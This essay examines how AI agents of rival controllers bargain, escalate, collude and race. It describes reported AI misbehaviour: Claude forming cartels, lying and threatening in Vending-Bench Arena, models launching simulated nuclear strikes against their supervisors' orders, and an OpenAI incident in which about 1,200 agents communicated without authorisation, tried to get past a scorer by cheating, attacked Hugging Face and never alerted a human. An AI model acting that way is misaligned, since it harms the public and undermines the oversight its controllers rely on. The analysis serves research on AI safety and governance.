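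Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so using the stronger model was worth 12–13% of the price to either side. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the Opus agents may have picked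 better opportunities.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference, so people with the weaker model could not easily make up for its weakness with tougher instructions.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. It compared DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators of the nine models tested, with three weaker models. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it accepted prices 7–14% lower than DeepSeek-R1 got when selling to a copy of itself. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid only 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from a copy of itself.

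The sellers' losses were worse than those percentages suggest, because the percentages measure the fall in price, not profit. If an item costs a seller 80 and the price drops from 100 to 86, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by 70%.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B did worst of the nine, exceeding its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. All these models are now old, but *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models, still found that the choice of model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in bargaining behaviour as the type of opponent did.

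### What a strong position is worth

A powerful faction has other advantages in bargaining, such as better information and less need for a deal. Today's agents seem to make poor use of both. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers influenced the final terms much more.

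*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and the language models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. In the models of conflict discussed earlier, a faction that would almost certainly win a war can demand nearly everything in peace. An agent that ignores its own strength would not make that demand. This flaw gives weaker factions some protection for now, but developers have strong reasons to fix it.

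Agents may lose more by bargaining slowly than by failing to agree. In a simulated supply chain, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with perfectly rational traders who did not know each other's private information. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for the rational traders. After accounting for losses from delay, the models kept 66% of the possible gains and the rational traders kept 96%.

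### Would the weaker side notice?

The participants in Project Deal rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, so both looked almost perfectly fair. Across the two mixed markets, 28 people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

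The survey covered only 28 people and could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, so it doesn't establish that people can't tell the difference. The participants were also trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues and may not have cared about three dollars. But they saw the results of all four markets side by side, and an ordinary customer who sees only one deal would find it harder to spot a bad one. A large company could compare thousands of contracts, so hidden losses would probably fall mainly on individuals and small firms.

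A weaker agent may also fail to notice that the other side is deceiving it. In another test by Anthropic, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues, and one company had trained both models. Competing firms would have more reason to mislead each other's agents, so the gap between strong and weak models could well be larger. A controller that kept the best model for itself could then gain a little from every trade without threatening anybody.

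### Simulated crises between states

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

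In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near a battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its already extreme choices more severe.

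Deadlines seemed to change behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. If the effect is real, a controller that tests its agents only in calm conditions may badly misjudge what they will do in a crisis.

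Shared training did not guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game had ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

The game encouraged some of this aggression. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, and some told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, and no real population was at risk. No people played the same game for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models.

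*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got much less alarming results by asking for a single recommendation with no opponent. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, along with others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The share of answers to the crisis scenarios that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

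The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. So 21 games are too few to establish that a model has a fixed strategic personality.

Controllers may not be able to count on their agents to obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises 2025 simulations with twelve models, in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so these experiments are more relevant to the advice AI might give leaders, or to conflicts inside computer networks, where agents can act directly.

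### When attacking first ends the game

A simpler experiment shows more clearly what makes agents attack. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which each agent chose every round whether to attack or do nothing. Attacking took the place of breaking the promise in the earlier promise game, and the outcomes were ranked the same way, but any attack ended the game.

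| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Adding a third agent would probably have led to more wars anyway, because one more agent could start one. But each agent was also more likely to attack, with 149 out of 240 (62%) attacking in three-agent games, compared with 79 out of 160 (49%) in two-agent games.

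Exchanging messages helped the agents avoid war, even though the messages weren't binding. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks. Knowing the number of rounds made war more likely. In a ten-round game, if both sides will attack in the last round, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Anthropic's Sonnet model never attacked in the basic two-agent game, but all its games ended in war when it knew how many rounds there would be.

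An attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate and repetition could not protect cooperation as it does in the earlier models. The experiment is therefore a fair representation of a first strike that permanently disarms a rival, but a poor one of repeated competition between companies. Each game also used copies of a single AI model, so the experiment did not test how agents from different developers would treat each other.

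### Groups and a scarce resource

Agents can also harm one another without attacking, by competing for the same resource at once. In another Anthropic test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent sent requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs accepted, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this kind of crowding with seven agents built on very small language models (124 million to 410 million parameters). In each round, every agent decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six agents at a time. If too many tried, the system overloaded. Johnson repeated the main experiments 20 times with 500 rounds each.

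An agent's language model estimates the probability f that demand will fit within capacity. A second number, p, sets how far the agent follows that forecast, so that it tries with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

If f is 0.7, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 70% of the time, while one with p = 0 does the opposite of the forecast and tries 30% of the time. In the most elaborate version, agents adjusted p and joined groups with a similar p. They usually settled into two opposed groups of three, with one agent on its own.

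Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce and increased it when the resource was plentiful. In a version with 15 agents, groups cut the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when there was room for 6 agents and raised it by about 9 points when there was room for 10. Groups of three limit how many agents try to use the resource at once. By the earlier formula for the effective number of factions, two groups of three and a single agent count as about 2.6 factions, while seven agents acting together count as 1.

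Two of the headline results are weaker than they sound. When the resource could serve only one agent, the system with groups was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time. But in an overloaded round the scoring counts staying away as a win, even for a driver with an empty battery who still needs the charger. These agents must therefore have earned roughly nine-tenths or more of their wins without using the resource.

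The simplest agents handled scarcity best, but Johnson had set them to try at exactly the rate that would match average demand to capacity. The more sophisticated agents had no such built-in advantage. With seven agents and one place, each simple agent tries once in seven rounds on average, and two or more collide in about 26% of rounds.

The agents in this study joined others with similar habits and had no controllers to serve, so their groups are not factions. Johnson wrote the grouping rule into the software, and leaves open whether agents would form groups without it. He reports that larger commercial models did even worse in the same game, so the models' small size probably doesn't explain the overloads. But unlike these agents, agents acting for real owners of electric cars could presumably pay for a place or agree to take turns.

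## Could agents of rival controllers collude, and against whom?

The agents of rival controllers can collude against the public or against their controllers. Perfectly loyal agents could collude against the public, since this makes money for their controllers at other people's expense. Agents that collude against their controllers must either have goals their controllers don't share or take orders from someone else.

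### Fixing prices

Economists use the Bertrand model to study how sellers undercut each other. Several sellers buy the same product at the same wholesale price, say 10, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If each round brings 100 customers willing to pay up to 20, and three sellers all charge 20, they split the customers and each make a profit of about 333. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 gets all 100 customers and makes 999. The others can undercut it in turn, and so on until the price reaches 10 and nobody makes a profit. Everyone charging 10 is a Nash equilibrium, since a seller that charges less loses money and one that charges more sells nothing.

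Sellers who meet repeatedly may be able to keep the price at 20. Suppose that if anyone undercuts, all of them charge 10 from then on. Let π be the sellers' total profit per round at the high price, n the number of sellers, and δ the chance of another round. A seller that keeps its price high expects π/n in each of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while one that undercuts gets about π once. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

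(π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to 1/(1 − δ) ≥ n

The sellers can fix prices only if they expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers, so price-fixing is easier when a few factions do all the selling.

Anthropic ran a Bertrand pricing game in 2026 with groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding in the first round, when one agent warned the others that a price war would destroy everyone's margins and offered to coordinate which of them would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

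The agreed minimum prices are clearer evidence of collusion than the matched prices, because fierce competition can also make prices identical. In the model, it drives every price to 10, and Anthropic did not publish how far the matched prices were above cost. But a public price list could plausibly let sellers collude without talking to each other. If rivals can see a price cut and match it before many customers have bought, the cut earns very little, so sellers have less reason to make it.

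In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested much simpler programs, which learned by repeatedly setting prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded with a price war, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This learning took a very long period of trial and error, while Anthropic's agents needed three rounds, probably because language models have read about cartels and can propose one in a sentence.

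Rivalry between the controllers doesn't protect customers much, since all the sellers benefit from a high price. Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices but lets them match a price they can see, so collusion without a private channel would be hard to prosecute. A controller that asked its agents only for profit could also truthfully say it never ordered a cartel.

Training can make cartels more or less likely. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case in which Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared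 when it left both out for Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore discourage cartels, but it has less reason to do so if its paying customers profit from them.

### Would agents side with each other against people?

Some plans for controlling advanced AI depend on agents not helping each other. A company might have one AI audit another's work, or rival controllers might count on their agents to expose each other's misconduct. These plans fail if an AI covers for the one it is supposed to watch.

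Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can readily prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that it gets harder as systems become more diverse and adversarial in their abilities, knowledge and roles, as with auditors, competitors and specialists. For example, a system that designs bridges and one that is rewarded for finding faults in them have no obvious shared goal. People can also deny the systems a shared clock, so that they can't act at an agreed moment, or run a saved copy of one system under altered conditions to see whether it would lie. But Drexler makes his strongest claim about systems that only answer questions. Agents that act through tools for days have many more chances to find each other.

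Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, disagreed with Drexler in a 2022 exchange on LessWrong. He described twenty systems, all much cleverer than people, that would do better by cooperating with each other than by betraying each other. He thought it arrogant to expect that people could set up the incentives well enough to stop them from cooperating. He argued that each system could consider the range of minds it might be dealing with, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People could not join the deal, in his view, because they can't model the systems well enough to know which ones would keep their promises.

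Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how those systems would protect anyone from the stronger ones that would follow within months. Drexler replied that systems limited to tasks such as engineering design, planning and security testing could help people build strong defences first. His plan works only if the defences are ready before the stronger systems arrive.

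Having many agents watch each other helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each of twenty agents has a 5% chance of reporting a plot to people. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they reason so similarly that either all of them report it or none does, the chance that all stay silent is 95%. Adding more agents makes discovery more likely only in the first case.

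Agents with different goals can still gain by colluding. Suppose two AIs and humanity each hold a third of the world's resources. If the AIs take humanity's third and split it evenly, each ends up with half. But one AI could gain just as much by joining humanity against the other, so the starting shares alone don't determine who gets left out.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a later LessWrong post, argues that people would be left out because the AIs could negotiate with each other much faster. It compares the AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still cooperated to exploit the people they conquered. In its main story, a member of a tribe offers to help one of two colonial powers trap the other. The two powers meet each other much more often than they meet him. The power he approached hints at his offer to win a point in another negotiation.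 The other power works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two then conspire against him.

A commenter objected that some AIs would probably share some human values, and that these would ally with people, much as democracies allied against the Axis powers in the Second World War. History has examples of both patterns. In the eighteenth century, Britain and France fought each other in North America alongside Native American allies, though those allies still lost most of their land in the long run. The comparison with a tribe also assumes that people are already the weaker party. People can interrupt the agents' negotiations as long as they control the power supply and can read the agents' messages.

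The disagreement mostly comes down to assumptions about the agents and their surroundings.

| | Collusion is harder if | Collusion is easier if |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims** | Each agent cares only about its own short task | Agents want lasting resources, or face the same obstacle |
| **Independence** | Agents differ in training and role | Agents are copies, or reason alike |
| **Communication** | People can read and stop messages | Agents have channels nobody monitors |
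| **Trust** | Agents can't check each other's promises | Agents can predict each other or inspect each other's code |
| **Informers** | An agent that reports a plot is heard and rewarded | Agents have no way to report, or nobody can check the report |

### Rivals that use the same model

The agents of rival controllers may be more alike than the controllers themselves, so rivalry may not provide the diversity that Drexler wants, even though each controller gives its agents different instructions and has reason to distrust the others. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objects that Drexler had pictured a world of many specialised AI services, combined like products in today's economy, whereas the field produced three big laboratories with three big models. Many rival businesses therefore run copies of the same model. Drexler has argued that such copies can still play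 very different roles and pursue different purposes if their prompts differ.

Several of Anthropic's experiments show how similarly copies of a model can behave when nothing prompts them to differ. In one, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

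Choosing the same title is harmless, but the same tendency could matter a lot in a market. If two competing shops ask copies of one model what to charge, they may get the same answer without exchanging a message. But similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

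These agents were copies with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Models from different companies can still make the same choices. In CoopEval, most of them defected without a mechanism. That is only weak evidence of similar reasoning, since any player that maximises its own score would also defect.

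Similar agents could also go wrong together. Anderson points out that something in the surroundings many agents share, such as a popular website, might make all of them misbehave at once. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. This would bring the twenty agents in the earlier example closer to the independent case. A controller that uses only one developer's models cannot easily follow this advice without buying from a competitor.

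### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents cooperating without permission happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three researchers to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

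It began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the discussion. They soon knew how to get the answers by cheating, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

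The agents organised themselves fairly well. Some specialised, while others handed out work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they also developed a way to prove who had written a message. The agents often followed these rules sensibly, but one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

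Many agents also helped the group to their own detriment. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, usually when they had little working time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. Others pressured volunteers who hesitated. In the models of cooperation discussed earlier, each agent cares only about its own controller's payoff, so it would have no reason to make such a sacrifice. But OpenAI's agents often reasoned that they should help their "peers" or the "collective".

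According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a few agents called the attack clearly unethical and left, and at times agents even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human. In the records, they found only three to six agents that had considered it, and some of those thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. A scheme that relies on agents to expose each other needs agents to report misconduct, not just refuse to take part in it. Giving agents a clear way to report misconduct, and rewarding them for using it, might help.

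The agents that joined the discussion were not a random sample. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% joined it. Of the tasks that came up in the discussion, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the discussion unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and such agents may have been easier to persuade. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems in the same test could be over 100 times lower with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

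The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They warned that it made mistakes, often accepted the agents' point of view, and might have misled the investigators. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted.

All these agents belonged to one developer. About 95% were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking the same kind of test and trying to get past the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one was likely to work for the rest. The incident shows that separating near-identical agents may not stop them from cooperating against their controller's instructions. It does not test Drexler's proposal, which depends on diverse systems with opposed roles, and it shows little about agents whose controllers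 compete.

### Training agents to work as a team

OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate from their training. It trains its models to split large tasks among copies, called subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried this habit over to situations where they lacked the tool and were supposed to work alone. It found rare cases during training in which agents left notes in shared systems and other agents discovered them. Some of these agents earned rewards, which reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

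This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reached it by looking back through records. A stronger test would be to train the same model without the teamwork exercises and see whether it still tried to communicate. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question. Anderson considers the link to this kind of training clear, and adds that this cause would be less worrying than agents learning to combine forces because doing so is useful for almost any goal. A developer could change its teamwork training, but would find it much harder to remove a strategy that helps with nearly every task.

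Developers are unlikely to give up such training, because teams of agents can take on larger jobs. Anderson expects developers to do more of it, and thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way. If several developers train agents this way, their agents may all learn to treat an unfamiliar agent as a colleague.

### Cooperation across developers

Direct evidence that agents of rival developers will side with each other against their controllers is weak. Two different models took part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had trained both. Anderson describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, found that copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. This also appears to be cooperation between copies of one company's model. The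 truces in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment resemble collusion between rivals' agents in one respect, because the agents had conflicting instructions and some abandoned theirs, but they too were copies of one model.

Agents from different developers could nevertheless cooperate by the same means. Any company's agents can read and write in public repositories. Future models from every developer may also learn about the Hugging Face incident from their training data, although Anderson doesn't expect this to have a large effect.

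The agents would also need a reason to cooperate. An agent handling loans for one bank normally gains nothing when a rival bank's agent succeeds. But if both banks use the same auditing software and reward their agents for passing its checks, each agent would benefit from learning how to fool it. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this position. Rival controllers that share auditors, scoring systems or safety tests may therefore unintentionally give their agents a common interest.

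An agent that trusts other agents too readily could also serve a rival controller. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code because the task did not call for it. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Both agents were OpenAI's, but a hostile controller could send an agent to give orders in the same way. From outside, this might look like collusion, although only one controller would gain.

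OpenAI is now building exercises that train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Controllers with rivals have a strong incentive to do the same, which should make it harder for agents to collude against them. Such training may not protect the public from collusion, since Claude formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents.

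## Is one controller, a few or many the safest arrangement?

Putting all advanced AI under one controller would end the fighting and collusion between rivals' agents, but it would leave nobody strong enough to resist that controller. Spreading it among thousands of controllers would have roughly the opposite effect. The table gives rough judgements of how three arrangements compare on four dangers, assuming that most agents do what their controllers want.

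| Danger | One controller | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abuse of power** | Highest, since nobody else has comparable agents | Lower, unless the few combine against everyone else | Lowest, as long as nobody pulls ahead |
| **Pressure to cut safety** | Low, once no rival is left | High, because each has a close rival | High, and hard to relieve by agreement |
| **Conflict between agents** | Mostly clumsiness among agents with the same goals | Rare but possibly very destructive | Frequent but mostly small |
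| **Misuse by small actors** | Lowest, if nobody steals the model | Depends on the least careful of the few | Highest |

The last row gives the main argument against having many controllers. Suppose each controller of a dangerous model independently has a 0.1% chance each year of deliberately causing a catastrophe with it. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 0.5% with five controllers and about 63% with 1,000. Developers can lower the risk by letting defenders use a model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, but only while they decide who gets access.

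### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to cut safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

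A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability and choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains about 0.01s. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its project is 0.01 less likely to succeed, which lowers the team's expected gain by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have won half the time,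 with no risk of disaster.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that fraction is above 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
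| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility reduces the danger in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team rarely beats four others.

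The race is more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when no team knows any. When capabilities are known, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would start racing, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, so a leader that knows its rival is close takes few precautions.

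Fear of domination can be treated in this model as a cause of enmity (e). If the winner could rule over the losers, e would be high, so anything that credibly limits what a winner can do also reduces the pressure to cut safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. In the two-team case with full knowledge, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a safe outcome from 33% to 58%. Collecting the money would be difficult, however, because the company that owed it would have just become extraordinarily powerful.

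Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. In their model, a lone team has no reason to cut safety and so never causes a disaster. A real lone team could still cause one through ignorance, and the model leaves out what it might do to people outside the race.

### When caution can last

Teams in that model choose their precautions once, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race between two companies. After about nine rounds, the leader wins a prize worth 100, or the two share it if they are tied. Unsafe development is faster and earns more each round, but a company that always chooses it has a probability p of losing everything in a setback.

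| | B is always safe | B is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is always safe** | 59 each | A gets 5.4, B gets 121.6(1 − p) |
| **A is always unsafe** | A gets 121.6(1 − p), B gets 5.4 | 68(1 − p) each |

If p is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. If it is above about 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria. If p is 60%, for example, two safe companies get 59 each, and one that switched to unsafe development would get 48.6. Two unsafe companies get 27.2 each, so they would more than double their payoffs by becoming safe together, but one that became safe alone would get only 5.4.

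Players who fell behind in the race were more inclined to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing the same race tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. A controller that lets its agents set the pace of development might therefore hesitate less than a human team would.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose a speed between pausing and racing, in a game where a setback hits only the reckless firm. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start with equal levels of safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Patience and faster safety research favour holding back, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed of development.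 Technical progress alone is therefore not enough, because each firm must also expect the other to slow down.

### One national or allied project

A merger would remove the need for that expectation, at least among the merged companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers combining all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

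The case for a single project is that Western companies would stop racing each other. Pooled chips might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. Thieves would have fewer places to attack, and the government could protect the project with its best security. Each project that builds the technology could also make a fatal mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of making one, the chance that at least one of five projects does is about 23%.

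Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging American AI projects would ease the race with China. China could merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American model, or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Regulation could restrain several Western companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies scrutinise each other's models and publish research to look responsible.

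They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. With several companies, experts at one can expose a hidden loyalty in another's model, and each has to sell good models to keep its customers. A single project could keep its best agents for itself and the government it worked with. Its founders could require it to license models to many competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a monopoly can abandon such a rule more easily than a competing company can abandon its customers, because the monopoly doesn't need the rule to survive.

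They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stress that nobody should be confident either way and that the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. They reach this conclusion partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that a merger cuts this risk by a quarter but raises the risk of dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI starts at 8%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds three, so it does more harm than good, but if it starts at 40%, the merger removes ten points and is clearly worthwhile. People who agree about politics may therefore disagree about the merger because they estimate the risk from misaligned AI differently.

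Rising costs won't necessarily force a merger. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two projects that split the revenue can each make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

An allied project could divide control among several governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, and Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss Forethought's "Intelsat model" in a related podcast. The model, named after the consortium that built an international satellite communications network, would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project, and its membership and voting rules could make a US-led coalition workable. However, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.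 The rules its members had negotiated for dividing costs and profits would then serve as a constitution, and countries that had stayed out would have no vote.

### Powers that check each other

When there are several powerful controllers, people can turn from one to another. A customer whose supplier cuts it off can find a new one, and a legislature that distrusts a president's AI advisers can consult different ones. This works only if the alternatives are independent, so five companies that all obey one president are a weaker check than two companies, a court and a parliament that act independently of the president.

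*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) therefore considers more than the number of companies. It divides society into people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems, and examines how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves between them. It proposes institutions modelled on the separation of powers and federalism, so that each group can restrain the others. Treating AI as a separate centre of power makes most sense for agents that nobody fully controls, since an obedient agent only adds to its controller's power. The paper acknowledges that its proposals depend on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies.

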